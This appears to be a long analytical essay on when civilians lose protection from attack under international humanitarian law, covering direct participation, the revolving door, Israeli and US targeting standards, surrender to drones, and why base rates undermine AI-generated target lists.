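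Whether a kidnapping counts as direct participation in hostilities may depend on its purpose, which observers may be unable to tell from the act itself. Melzer (2008), in *Fifth Expert Meeting on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, reports that one group of experts wanted to classify hostage-taking by its purpose. They would have counted kidnappings in Iraq and Afghanistan that aimed to make foreign troops withdraw. They found the classification harder where the kidnappers mainly wanted money for the war, and almost impossible where the motive was purely criminal. Schmitt would count a kidnapping for ransom if the money was to pay for hostilities, but not if the kidnappers meant to keep it, even though the abduction and the ransom note could be identical in both cases. Under the final Guidance, this inference about purpose is unnecessary because the abuse of captives is generally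 outside the conduct of hostilities, although soldiers may still use force to rescue them.

Even a clear wish to harm soldiers does not establish belligerent nexus. Rioters who throw petrol bombs at a patrol may be protesting against the government without fighting for the other side. The organisers of the 2008 meeting gave this as their reason for requiring that an act both support one party and harm another. Without the first requirement, an army could treat a violent demonstration as a battle. Schmitt would require only one of the two, because some groups oppose every side, as he says Shia militias did early in the Iraq war. His wording would make the inference easier, since soldiers can often see whom an act harms but not whom it helps. It would also bring the rioters closer to being lawful targets, although he excludes civil unrest and theft for personal gain. Soldiers would therefore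 still have to find out whether an act was part of the war.

These cases also weaken one of Schmitt's reasons for counting doubtful acts as direct participation. He argues that a civilian in a grey area has, by definition, already chosen to take some part in the conflict. That is true of someone who assembles bombs, where the doubt is about how directly the work causes harm. But refugees on a road or a woman defending her house may not be taking part at all, and they cannot avoid suspicion by keeping away from the war, because the fighting has reached them.

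### Why more footage may not help

An observation supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. Suppose thieves and rebels carry crates of rifles in the same way. A guard who sees someone carrying a crate can't tell which he is watching, even with a sharper picture or an hour of footage instead of a minute. To infer the carrier's purpose, he needs other evidence, such as where the rifles go next or whom the carrier phoned beforehand.

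Whether an act appears hostile depends partly on the setting. In 2005 one expert recalled that when coalition forces were fighting insurgents openly in Iraq, they were likely to target almost any civilian with a weapon. After the fall of Baghdad, the occupying forces allowed civilians to keep firearms to defend themselves, so a patrol could no longer infer that a man was hostile just because he had a rifle in the street. Other acts have fewer innocent explanations. At the 2006 meeting another expert said that possessing a weapon in Iraq was neither illegal nor uncommon, but that soldiers would probably take the transfer of rocket-propelled grenades between vehicles as a sign of direct participation. They could draw that conclusion because they knew what civilians in Iraq ordinarily kept at home.

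Computer scientists call a more general version of this problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means working out what an agent wants from what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that behaviour alone is not enough to determine what an agent wants, however much of it one observes. They describe a person by two hidden parts. A reward function, R, assigns each action in each situation a number that represents how much the person values it. A planner, p, turns those values into conduct and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, π, which lists what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function together fit the observations if p(R) = π.

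Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, π. Even then, any reward function R fits, because there is always a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. A second construction is closer to the guard's problem. Someone who wants R and pursues it competently behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite, −R, and always picks the worst means of getting it. If −p is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then −p(−R) = p(R). A lifetime of film of the rebel would therefore fit a man who wants to arm the insurgents and, equally well, a loyal supporter of the government who is hopeless at helping it.

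Nobody would believe the second account, but preferring the simplest explanation does not rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By that measure the reversed account is about as simple as the original, since it needs only two extra minus signs. Some absurd accounts, such as one in which a person wants nothing and mechanically carries out π, are simpler than any realistic one, which has to include human aims and errors. The result depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann call this part of their argument semi-formal because nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language. They conclude that observers need "normative assumptions" about people's aims or rationality, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about who is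 behaving irrationally, so they must share many of these assumptions.

The thief and the rebel pose an easier problem than this theorem does, because both presumably act sensibly and would behave differently from each other in other situations. If a government agent offered a good price for the rifles, the thief would sell them and the rebel would not. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that an observer can resolve this kind of ambiguity by seeing people act optimally in a wide enough range of environments, but the guard has only one night and one environment to go on.

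The harder problem arises when observers are wrong about what sensible people do. Naiz Mohamed, the farmer in Paktika, went on digging after the warning shots, and the officer who reviewed his killing thought an enemy would probably have reacted. On that assumption, Mohamed's failure to stop was evidence that he was a farmer. Someone who assumed any innocent person would drop the shovel and run would draw the opposite conclusion from the same behaviour. More film of the digging could not show which assumption was right, but someone who knew how farmers in Paktika behaved near gunfire might have known.

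The theorem is a reason to doubt that enough surveillance will eventually reveal people's purposes. It does not prove that inferring purpose is hopeless, because soldiers always start with some assumptions and can also question people, consult informants or search a vehicle. But the assumptions have to come from something other than surveillance, and they are least reliable where the observer is a stranger. One of the experts in 2005 made a similar point about "hostile intent", the test in rules of engagement. The expert warned that soldiers find behaviour hard to interpret in an unfamiliar culture, and that the term could become a "blank check" for reckless ones.

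### Losing protection without being to blame

Because belligerent nexus is a property of the act, a person can lose protection from attack without having done anything wrong. Melzer says this may happen to civilians whom a party forces to take part, and even to children under fifteen, whom IHL forbids recruiting. A child who is firing at soldiers may still be a lawful target. At the 2006 meeting, an expert described civilians in the Vietnam War who had to carry ammunition several hundred miles through the jungle. Fighters used the rockets and mortar rounds as soon as they arrived, then sent the carriers back for more. The carriers had committed no crime, but the expert asked whether they had lost their protection. Under Melzer's rule, duress would not preserve it. His exception covers only people who are totally unaware of their role, like the driver with the hidden bomb, or who have entirely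 lost their physical freedom of action. Someone who carries shells because of a threat to his family knows what he is doing and can still control his movements, so the exception does not cover him.

Moral philosophers disagree about whether such a person is a proper target. Since 1977 the leading traditional account has been Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, which holds that people lose their right not to be killed when they threaten the lives of others. Soldiers on both sides may therefore kill one another, whatever they are fighting for, and neither side may target civilians. Thomas Nagel, quoted in *The Traditional Theory of the Just War*, explains that "innocent" in this tradition means "currently harmless" and has nothing to do with guilt. A child with a loaded rifle is blameless but not innocent in this sense. The law similarly applies the same rules on fighting to both sides,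 even if one of them is waging an unlawful war, a standard principle that Chehtman describes in *Combatant Privilege in Asymmetrical Warfare*.

A person is liable to attack, in Jeff McMahan's sense, if killing them would not violate their rights. In *Justification and Liability in War*, McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for a threat of wrongful harm. Posing a threat is not enough, so a soldier who defends a country against aggression does not become liable by shooting at the invaders. A person can also be liable without posing the threat themselves. Seth Lazar illustrates both points in *The Morality and Law of War*. A politician who sends soldiers to fight an unjust war might be liable without threatening anyone in person. A child soldier who is heavily drugged and has a gun held to his head might not be liable, despite the threat he poses.

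McMahan's account and IHL agree about the driver who knows nothing of the bomb and the woman who shoots at looters. They disagree about the politician, whom IHL protects as long as he remains a civilian and takes no direct part in hostilities, and about the child, whom it might not protect. The child's lack of liability does not mean that a soldier must let him shoot. The legal philosopher Victor Tadros stresses that liability is only one of several grounds on which killing can be permitted. The soldier might have another justification for killing the child, but could not claim that the child had lost the right to live.

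The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff objects that soldiers in a just war also threaten innocent people with wrongful harm, for instance when they bomb a target with civilians nearby. If responsibility for such a threat makes a person liable to attack, these soldiers are liable too, and soldiers on both sides are moral equals, which is the view McMahan set out to refute. Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on whether a justified act can make someone liable.

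Lazar raises a different difficulty in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*. If slight responsibility for an unjust war makes people liable to attack, a great many civilians who supported or paid for the war are liable. If liability requires serious responsibility, many of the soldiers fighting the war are not liable, because their leaders deceived or coerced them. So a country defending itself would either be free to kill civilians or be unable to fight without wronging most of the soldiers it killed.

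McMahan's standard is also harder to apply in the field. A soldier would have to know whether the war was just, what a potential target believed about it, and who had pressured that person. Lazar objects in *Just War Theory* that the cases philosophers discuss assume complete knowledge, while people at war decide under radical uncertainty. This is a reason to keep rules based on status or conduct even if McMahan is right about liability. *Limiting the Killing in War* describes Walzer as accepting a wide gap between the conventions of war and ordinary morality, and McMahan as wanting the rules to distribute harm, as far as possible, according to individual liability. Other philosophers accept Walzer's conclusions but not his reasons, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists many attempts to find a firmer basis for those conclusions.

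The practical argument is strongest for status, because soldiers can see a uniform but not the wearer's conscience. It is weaker for direct participation in hostilities, where soldiers must already infer a purpose they cannot see, though McMahan's standard would require them to find out more. If a fourteen-year-old boy is carrying shells to a mortar crew, the soldiers under fire from that crew can usually tell what the delivery is for. To know whether he is morally liable to be killed, they would also have to learn who sent him and what would have happened to him if he had refused.

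## When does protection end, and when does it return?

Under Article 51(3), civilians lose protection "for such time as" they take a direct part in hostilities, but the article does not define when that time starts or stops. Soldiers who could lawfully have shot the boy while he was carrying shells to a mortar crew may be unsure whether they can still do so after he has gone home, or the next morning. Lawyers who agree that he took a direct part may still disagree by hours, or even months, about how long he remains a target.

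### From preparation to return

Melzer counts preparation for a specific hostile act, the journey to it, the act and the return as one period of participation. A civilian who loads bombs onto an aircraft for an attack is already taking part, even if the aircraft will not leave until the next day and the pilot will choose the target in flight. Buying or hiding weapons for no particular operation does not count. The journey begins when someone physically sets out on the operation. The return ends when that person has separated from the operation, for example by putting the weapons away and going back to other work. Someone who attacks a computer network from a bedroom makes no journey, so the period covers only the attack and the preparation that forms part of it.

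Walking away from the scene does not restore protection. A fighter who leaves an ambush still carrying his rifle is withdrawing, not surrendering, and soldiers may pursue and shoot him. Most of the ICRC's experts accepted this, though some feared it would encourage needless attacks on people who had finished fighting.

Boothby (2010), a Royal Air Force lawyer, argues in *And for Such Time as* that Melzer makes the period of lost protection too short at both ends. He would extend it until the person has completed the return journey. He also thinks that hiding a weapon may be preparation for the next attack rather than the end of the last one. On this view, a regular fighter who cleans his rifle and keeps it hidden for the next engagement is taking part the whole time. Boothby is closer to Melzer on bomb-making than his criticism suggests. He would count assembling a bomb for a particular mission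 as taking part, but not stockpiling bombs for unspecified future attacks.

Participants in the ICRC's meetings stressed that civilians should lose their protection only for "recognizable and proximate preparations". Boothby rejects this because the nature of an act does not depend on whether the enemy can recognise it. That is a reasonable definition, but soldiers cannot apply it without knowing what a man has put under his floor and why. Just Security's *“Hunting” the October 7 Attackers* (2026) describes the view of the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein, who also favoured a longer period without protection, extending as far "upstream" and "downstream" from the fighting as is reasonably required.

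### The revolving door

Suppose a farmer who belongs to no armed group buries a bomb one night, hides his tools and waters his field in the morning. In Melzer's reading, he regained protection when he put the tools away, and he will lose it again if he goes out to bury another bomb the following week. Lawyers call this the "revolving door" of civilian protection. Soldiers may still arrest the farmer in his field, but may use force only under the rules of law enforcement or self-defence.

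Melzer calls the revolving door "an integral part, not a malfunction" of international humanitarian law, because it prevents attacks on people who pose no military threat at the time. He argues that a civilian's behaviour depends on constantly changing circumstances, so even repeated participation "does not allow a reliable prediction as to future conduct". For example, a farmer may have planted bombs because a local commander threatened his family, and that commander may since have left the area.

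Melzer also gives a purely legal reason: direct participation refers to specific acts. Article 51(3) removes protection only during participation itself, so this reason would hold even if prediction became very accurate. A program that was right nine times out of ten about who would plant a bomb next Saturday would still only be forecasting participation.

Boothby thinks experience supports the opposite prediction. Between attacks, a persistent fighter is probably checking his equipment, talking to associates and refining his plans. Boothby would therefore restore protection after isolated or sporadic acts but not between repeated ones. He argues that the treaty's wording allows this, since a person can participate in a series of events as well as in a single one. He and Melzer rely on the same passage of the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, but Boothby emphasises the duration of participation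 and Melzer the danger the civilian poses. According to the passage, a civilian is unprotected "for as long as his participation lasts" and may not be attacked afterwards, because he is no longer a danger.

Boothby's other objection, like Watkin's complaint about army cooks, is about fairness. Soldiers can be targeted at any time, but the farmer who plants bombs is protected for most of the week. Seeing this may make soldiers lose respect for the law, which would endanger civilians who never fight. Schmitt warns more broadly in *The Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities* that repeatedly favouring humanity over military necessity will make states sceptical of the ICRC's text.

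The complaint about part-time fighters is much older than the Protocol. The code that Francis Lieber wrote for the Union army in 1863 denied prisoner-of-war treatment to men who fought "with intermitting returns to their homes", and compared them to highway robbers and pirates.

According to Hays Parks, in private correspondence with Boothby in 2009, the United States rejected the revolving door and treated repeated participation as evidence that a person was continuously engaged in hostilities. Such a person remained a target, whatever he was doing, until he clearly disengaged. Boothby agrees that people who choose to fight repeatedly should bear the risk that the enemy will not notice when they stop. If soldiers take reasonable precautions and still kill someone who has quit, he considers the killing wrongful but not criminal. Schmitt would accept a long period without fighting as an alternative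 to a clear act of withdrawal.

But a man who belongs to no group cannot resign from one. The farmer could tell the nearest patrol that he has stopped, but the insurgents might kill him for it. If he stays at home, he looks like someone resting between attacks. It is also hard to say how many acts, over how many months, make participation persistent rather than sporadic. Under Melzer's rule, by contrast, soldiers who have already watched the farmer plant three bombs must arrest him or catch him planting a fourth, and an arrest may be impossible in a village that insurgents control.

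### Members of armed groups

Civilians regain protection each time they stop taking part in hostilities, which is known as the "revolving door". Melzer does not extend this to organised fighters. He accepts that doing so would give them a large advantage over soldiers and encourage armed groups to operate as "farmers by day and fighters by night". Under the ICRC's approach, a fighter with a lasting combat role, called a continuous combat function, can be targeted even at home or asleep.

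The role begins when someone takes it up in practice, with or without formal enrolment. A recruit whom the group has trained and equipped to fight may have the role before his first battle. The role ends when he stops performing it, which he can show by moving away from the group for good and returning to civilian life, or by switching permanently to political work. Someone who goes home after basic training is like a reservist, and remains a civilian unless the group calls him back.

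Soldiers may therefore attack the farmer while he waters his field if he plants his weekly bomb as a member of an armed group, but not if he acts on his own initiative. Melzer defends the revolving door for participation that is "spontaneous, unorganized or sporadic", and Boothby points out that this leaves the position of someone who fights regularly but alone unclear. Other parts of Melzer's text suggest that such a man keeps a civilian's intermittent protection, since he does not belong to a group.

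Past acts still matter under the ICRC's approach. Melzer says that repeated participation in support of a group can reveal a continuous combat function if the circumstances point to a lasting role. The acts are then evidence of the person's current role, not a prediction of what he will do next. Troops under attack seldom know a gunman's role in an organisation, so they can usually attack him only while he is fighting. Forces who plan an operation with solid intelligence about his role can attack him at other times.

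Under the US approach, a member of an armed group engaged in hostilities can be attacked from the time he joins until he leaves, even if he has no combat function. The *Law of War Manual*, as Just Security quotes it, allows attacks on anyone "formally or functionally part of" such a group, because members share the group's hostile intent.

Ohlin (2011), in *Targeting Co-Belligerents*, favours redefined concepts of status, such as membership, for a different reason. He argues that one person can rarely threaten a state alone, so a lawful targeted killing needs a principle that links the individual to a dangerous group. Direct participation is one candidate, but he observes that "nobody really knows" what it means. He thinks criminal-law concepts such as conspiracy, which appear to protect people better, protect them less when there is no trial. He prefers membership because it is more public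 and transparent. Membership works well for groups with a clear structure but less well for the loose networks he describes elsewhere in the chapter, where people share slogans but no commander.

Proving that someone has left can be just as hard. A draft Canadian manual quoted by Boothby kept members of a group targetable until they disengaged in a way the enemy could objectively recognise. In *Al Ginco v. Obama* (2009), an American court had to decide whether a detainee still had a relationship with al-Qaeda and the Taliban. It considered the nature of the original relationship, what had happened since and how much time had passed, and found that the relationship had ended. The case concerned detention, not attack, but the same factors could help an analyst decide how much an old association still proves.

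### The Israeli judgment and the attackers of 7 October

The Supreme Court of Israel ruled on this question in *The Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. The Government of Israel* (2006), before the ICRC published its category for armed groups. The court regarded members of terrorist organisations as civilians, who became targets only if they took a direct part in hostilities. According to Boothby, the government had argued that customary law set no limit on how long an attacker could then strike them. The court rejected this argument and held that the words "for such time" bound Israel as customary law.

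The court then described two clear cases. A civilian who takes part once or sporadically, and then detaches himself completely or for a long period, regains protection, and the army may not attack him for what he did before. A civilian who joins a terrorist organisation and commits a chain of hostile acts loses protection for the whole time, because his rest between acts is "nothing other than preparation" for the next one. The court left the cases in between to be examined individually. It also required the army to arrest people instead of killing them where that was possible without too much risk to soldiers.

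For an active fighter in a group, the court's approach leads to much the same result as Melzer's, but the court lengthened the period of participation, while Melzer removes the fighter from the category of civilians. The results may differ for a trained recruit who has not yet fought, because he may have a continuous combat function but has not committed the chain of hostilities in the court's example.

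The judgment now bears on an Israeli campaign against people who took part in the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas and other groups killed about 1,200 people. Just Security summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report of May 2026 that a task force had identified and killed hundreds of participants. The task force reportedly used captured videos, facial recognition, intercepted communications and location data. Its targets ranged from senior Hamas commanders to a man who had driven a tractor through the border fence. *Israel's Gaza revenge list* (Crissy, 2026) reports that the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, formed a unit to kill everyone who took part, and that officials intended to continue despite the ceasefire of October 2025.

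According to media reports cited by Just Security, the Israeli army's international lawyers advised that lethal force must be used to prevent future harm, not to punish past acts. On this basis, the army reportedly refused to approve some strikes on people whose only known involvement was on 7 October. A spokesperson appeared to reject these accounts, saying that the army acted against all participants "regardless of their membership in a terrorist organization" and in accordance with international law.

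Just Security concludes that taking part in the 7 October attack cannot by itself justify a strike years later. Even Dinstein's generous reading would not extend the period that far, and someone who took part once and then withdrew fits the first of the Israeli court's clear cases. But an attacking force may use that participation as evidence that the person is still a member of an armed group or is preparing another attack. A ceasefire does not change this analysis while the conflict continues, and a wish for revenge does not make an otherwise lawful strike unlawful. Israel can also prosecute participants whom it may not attack, and hundreds are in custody awaiting trial.

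Public accounts of strikes often mention a person's past and present roles together. i24NEWS, in *IDF* (October 2026), reported that Israeli forces had killed a Hamas commander involved in abducting six people from Kibbutz Be'eri, and an Islamic Jihad commander who had also taken part in the attack. If both men still held those commands, that alone made them lawful targets, regardless of their part in the attack. The tractor driver is a harder case because, unless he belonged to an armed group or had returned to hostilities, video of him at the fence would prove only that he was a lawful target that day.

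### When the evidence is older than the decision

Facial recognition can match a man to a video from 2023, but it cannot show what he has done since. Software that ranks people by weeks of movements or contacts has a similar limitation because it estimates a lasting trait, such as how closely someone's habits resemble those of known fighters, while a civilian's protection depends on what they are doing now. AI-generated target lists can therefore include people who fit the pattern but are protected at the time of the strike.

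Suppose the farmer who plants bombs on his own goes out every Saturday. A program scores him from 0 to 1 on his last 28 days of movements and flags anyone above 0.80. It updates its scores at half past midnight. The figures are invented, and the last column follows Melzer's reading.

| Time | What the farmer does | Stored score | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:00 | Waters his field | 0.87 | Protected |
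| 19:00 | Eats with his family | 0.87 | Protected |
| 20:00 | Fits a detonator to the bomb he will plant tonight | 0.87 | Lawful target: preparation |
| 21:00 | Carries the bomb to the road | 0.87 | Lawful target: journey |
| 22:00 | Buries it | 0.87 | Lawful target: the act |
| 23:00 | Walks home with his tools | 0.87 | Lawful target: return |
| 00:00 | Hides the tools and goes to bed | 0.87 | Protected |
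| 01:00 | Sleeps | 0.93 | Protected |

His legal status changes twice during the evening, but the program flags him throughout. His score changes only once, rising after he has regained protection, because the program has added another night trip to his record. He is a lawful target for four of the week's 168 hours, about 2.4% of the time. The program correctly identifies him as someone who plants bombs, but an attack at a randomly chosen hour would almost always kill a protected civilian.

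Boothby would probably regard the farmer as a lawful target all week because he takes part repeatedly. Melzer would reach the same result if the farmer had a continuous combat function in an armed group. A score based on lasting habits is better suited to identifying repeated participation or a continuous combat function, but it may still measure the wrong trait. Melzer says membership cannot depend on family ties or abstract affiliation, but a fighter's brother may visit the same houses and phone the same people as the fighter.

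Stored evidence also affects how soon someone can stop being a suspect. Suppose the program instead flags anyone who has made at least two night trips in the previous 28 days. A man who makes a night trip on four Saturdays in a row and then stops will remain on the list until the third Saturday after his last trip. With a 90-day window, he would stay on it for almost twelve weeks. Lawyers disagree about how long a former fighter must stay away before he regains protection, but the software's designer may settle the matter in practice by choosing a window that gives accurate scores on old data.

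One safer use of such a score is to decide where to point a camera, so an analyst can check what the person is doing before anyone orders an attack. The check also goes out of date. The ICRC says that users of autonomous weapons must account for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike. If someone activates a weapon at 21:00 to search for the farmer for six hours, the farmer will, in Melzer's reading, be protected for the last three hours of the search.

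### Surrender and wounds

Suppose the farmer's bomb explodes early, at 22:10, and knocks him unconscious. He was a lawful target a minute before, but he is now hors de combat and protected from attack, even though his stored score is still 0.87. The same would be true of a uniformed soldier or a full-time member of an armed group, so the argument over repeated participation doesn't affect this case. Even someone who accepts the broadest view of membership needs current information before attacking.

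Surrender can be just as quick, but the person must communicate it. Article 41 protects a person who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" but does not prescribe a sign. Soldiers may raise their hands, drop their weapons or wave a white cloth. Under the Hague Regulations of 1907, a white flag identifies someone authorised to negotiate with the enemy, but soldiers widely use it to surrender. An observer must therefore interpret a range of signals, some improvised, and consider that a surrender may be feigned.

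In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that an inability to recognise surrender need not rule out an autonomous weapon that strikes soon after launch, because its targets have little opportunity to surrender in between. Weapons that operate for long periods or with a high degree of autonomy are harder to defend, since people may surrender while the weapon is still searching for them. A missile that hits a trench ten seconds after launch may kill a man who has just raised his hands, whether a person or a computer aimed it. If a drone circles the trench for an hour, he has time to surrender, but the drone may still kill him if it cannot recognise that he has done so.

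Russian soldiers in Ukraine have surrendered to drones, though with people watching through the drones' cameras. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier, Ruslan Anitin, gestured to the Ukrainian drones above his trench. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the operators dropped a note telling him to follow a drone, and he walked behind it to Ukrainian lines. Ukraine's "I Want to Live" project had already published instructions for surrendering to drones. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers had surrendered to its drones and ground robots without any Ukrainian infantry present.

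To surrender, Anitin had to attract attention, the operators had to work out what he meant, and both sides needed a way to agree on what he should do next. An autonomous weapon could accept such a surrender only if its designers had enabled it to stop attacking, issue instructions and hand the person over to someone. Recognising raised hands would not be enough if the soldier then had to cross a minefield, or if his own side fired at him and he ran for cover.

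A badly wounded person may be unable to make any sign, and Article 41 does not require one. On a thermal camera, an unconscious fighter may look like one who is asleep or lying in wait with a rifle. The unconscious fighter is protected, but the other two remain lawful targets. An observer might be able to distinguish them by blood, a missing limb or a weapon lying out of reach, if the camera can show such details and there is time to look.

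## How sure must an attacker be?

IHL does not forbid every attack made in doubt, because certainty is rare in war. Attackers must try to find out whether a person is a lawful target, and must treat that person as protected if serious doubt remains. Lawyers and governments describe the threshold in phrases such as "reasonable certainty", almost never in numbers.

### Checking, and what to assume when checking fails

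Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, divides this duty into gathering information, assessing its reliability, judging what the facts mean in law, and singling out the actual person or object. For the man digging by the road, an analyst would have to study the film, assess how often such film is misleading, decide whether the digging is direct participation in hostilities, and make sure that the man about to be attacked is still the same man. Sari argues that the duty applies to the specific person attacked. This leaves open who performs it when a weapon selects that person by itself.

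What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones, so staff with a week to plan a strike must do more than a patrol under fire. Melzer adds that the duty continues after the attack begins. If it becomes apparent that the target is protected, those responsible must cancel or suspend the attack.

If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires an attacker to presume that he is. But the man by the road may clearly be a civilian while nobody knows what he is burying. Melzer therefore argues that if it is unclear whether an act amounts to direct participation in hostilities, an attacker must presume that it does not. He applies this presumption even more strongly to doubt about whether someone has joined an armed group. The ICRC's experts, who agreed on little else, agreed that people should be presumed protected in cases of doubt.

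Melzer asks for the certainty that people can reasonably achieve in the situation, given the intelligence they have, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision would do to their own forces or to protected people. He does not require the proof a criminal court would need. Soldiers who cannot reach that certainty can rely only on the rules of law enforcement and self-defence.

Some states read the presumption more narrowly. Schmitt (2024), in *Naval War College situation*, notes that some parties to the Protocol do not think the presumption overrides a commander's duty to protect the troops, and cites the British manual as an example. NATO's doctrine, as quoted by Sari, defines "positive identification" as recognition that gives "reasonable certainty" that an entity is a valid military objective. The doctrine defines the entity by its function and location, so an attacker can meet the standard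 without learning anyone's name.

### The American presumption of 2023

The US Defense Department denied that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status when it first published its *Law of War Manual* in 2015. It argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than is possible in war and encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. Scholars and members of Congress objected strongly. In March 2022 the department's General Counsel, Caroline Krass, promised Congress a review, and in July 2023 the department reversed its position.

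*The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024) reports that the revised manual requires commanders to presume that a person is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. They need "an honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful, and must take feasible precautions to check this belief, such as reviewing how reliable the information is or gathering more from the air. If they do this in good faith, they may attack "even if they have some doubt". The manual sets no "fixed standard of evidence or proof", but speculation is not enough. In the manual's example, a commander knows only that someone is a man of military age. The man's age and sex may be relevant, but they are not enough by themselves to make him a target.

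The legal website Lawfare observed that the effect of the change depends on what it takes to overcome the presumption. A commander who has no information about a person must presume that the person is a civilian. If there is some information, the outcome depends on the word "indicates", which could mean that the evidence makes a hostile explanation likely or merely that it points toward one. A military lawyer complained about the same gap in the Lieber Institute's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*. Doubt almost always exists in targeting, the lawyer wrote, so an adviser who tells a commander to presume civilian status in case of doubt must also be able to say how much certainty overcomes that presumption.

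Since then, journalists and campaigners have reported changes to the people who apply these rules more than to the wording. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary’s Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams that worked to limit harm to civilians. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. By August 2026 there was talk of a partial restoration, according to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*. These cuts matter because the standard depends on the information available, and a commander with fewer people to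 question a report has less information that could rebut it.

### "Near certainty"

The Obama administration adopted a stricter test, as a matter of policy, for strikes away from recognised battlefields. The White House's *U.S. Policy Standards and Procedures for the Use of Force*, published in 2013, required near certainty that the terrorist target was present and that no non-combatants would be injured or killed. A footnote stated that not all men of military age near a target count as combatants.

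The requirement of near certainty that a target was present covered whether the right man was in the house, but left open how strong the evidence had to be that he was a terrorist. The fuller guidance that the government released after a lawsuit referred to an identified high-value terrorist "or other lawful terrorist target" (Utah Public Radio, 2016). The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) pointed out that even this fuller text did not explain what kind of intelligence a decision to kill required.

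Joe Biden's 2022 policy required near certainty that the individual was a member of an approved group. But Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action* leaves open what near certainty means in practice, noting that a strike in Somalia under the same standard reportedly caused an unexpected casualty. A single casualty does not discredit the standard, since near certainty allows for occasional mistakes. Judging whether officials' confidence was justified would require comparing it with the results of many strikes.

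A president can also change such a policy without changing the law. Donald Trump's first administration replaced Obama's rules but kept the requirement of near certainty that no civilians would be harmed, according to Just Security's *Assessing Biden’s Counterterrorism Rules*. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reported that in 2025 Hegseth signed a directive that loosened Biden's limits and widened the range of people commanders could target.

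### Why there is no percentage

Schmitt thinks the degree of certainty the law requires depends on the circumstances. A sentry who sees a man running at the gate with a bag has seconds to decide, and everyone in the guardhouse may die if the sentry waits, but a planner who wants to strike the same man at home next week can wait for better evidence. A single threshold would be too strict for the sentry or too lax for the planner.

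A numerical threshold would also look more precise than the judgement behind it. Nobody in an operations room can measure the probability that a particular farmer is laying a bomb, so an officer who had to be 90% sure might just write down 90%. A 90% threshold is politically objectionable too, because a government that adopted it would be announcing that it accepted killing one civilian for every nine fighters.

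But people interpret verbal standards differently. In 1951 Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, found that colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" had different odds in mind, ranging from about 20% to 80%. Two officers who both demand "reasonable certainty" may differ just as widely without knowing it.

Geoffrey Corn, a former US Army lawyer, proposed a middle course in *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component* (2012). He would borrow graded standards from American law on searches and arrests, such as reasonable suspicion and probable cause, and require more information in some settings than in others. These standards would give commanders different levels of certainty to apply, without assigning a percentage to each.

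Decision theory can supply a threshold. Suppose that killing a civilian by mistake is k times as bad as letting a fighter go. Someone who wants to minimise expected harm should then fire only if the probability that the target is a fighter exceeds k/(k + 1). The threshold is 90% if the mistake is nine times as bad, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad. By this formula, the sentry may need less certainty than the planner, because letting an attacker through the gate would be a disaster, which makes k smaller.

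Under the same formula, if letting the man go would be ten times as bad as killing a civilian, the threshold falls to about 9%, and the sentry should shoot even if the man is about 91% likely to be harmless. Adil Haque, a law professor at Rutgers University and a critic of the 2015 manual, rejects this kind of unlimited balancing. In *Killing in the Fog of War* (2012) and *Law and Morality at War* (2017), he argues that soldiers may not deliberately kill people unless they reasonably believe them to be lawful targets, and that soldiers must accept some extra risk to avoid killing civilians. His standard requires a reasonable belief rather than a specific probability, but it rules out shooting at 9%, because the sentry can't reasonably believe that the man is an attacker while thinking he probably isn't.

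### What happens when fighters are rare

Whatever threshold one chooses, people tend to overestimate how close the evidence brings them to it. They notice how well a sign fits a fighter and forget how many civilians also show it. If actual targets are a small share of everyone observed (a low base rate), even a good test will mostly flag people who are not targets.

Suppose a region has 1,000,000 inhabitants, of whom 1,000 are fighters, and a program searches their movements for signs of bomb-laying. It flags 90% of the fighters and 1% of the civilians, so its makers could truthfully describe it as 99% accurate. But because there are so many more civilians than fighters, it flags 9,990 civilians and 900 fighters. Only about 8% of the people on the list are fighters, and an officer who attacked everyone on it would kill about eleven civilians for each fighter.

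Reducing the false alarms helps a great deal, as these figures for the same region show.

| Civilians wrongly flagged | Fighters on the list | Civilians on the list | Share who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |

Even with a tenth of the false alarms, slightly less than half of the people on the list would be permissible targets. For 90% of them to be permissible targets, the program could wrongly flag no more than one civilian in ten thousand.

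The strength of a clue is easier to see in its likelihood ratio, which is how much more often a behaviour occurs among fighters than among civilians. In the first row the ratio is 90% divided by 1%, or 90. To find out what a clue does to the odds, one multiplies:

odds after the clue = odds before the clue × likelihood ratio

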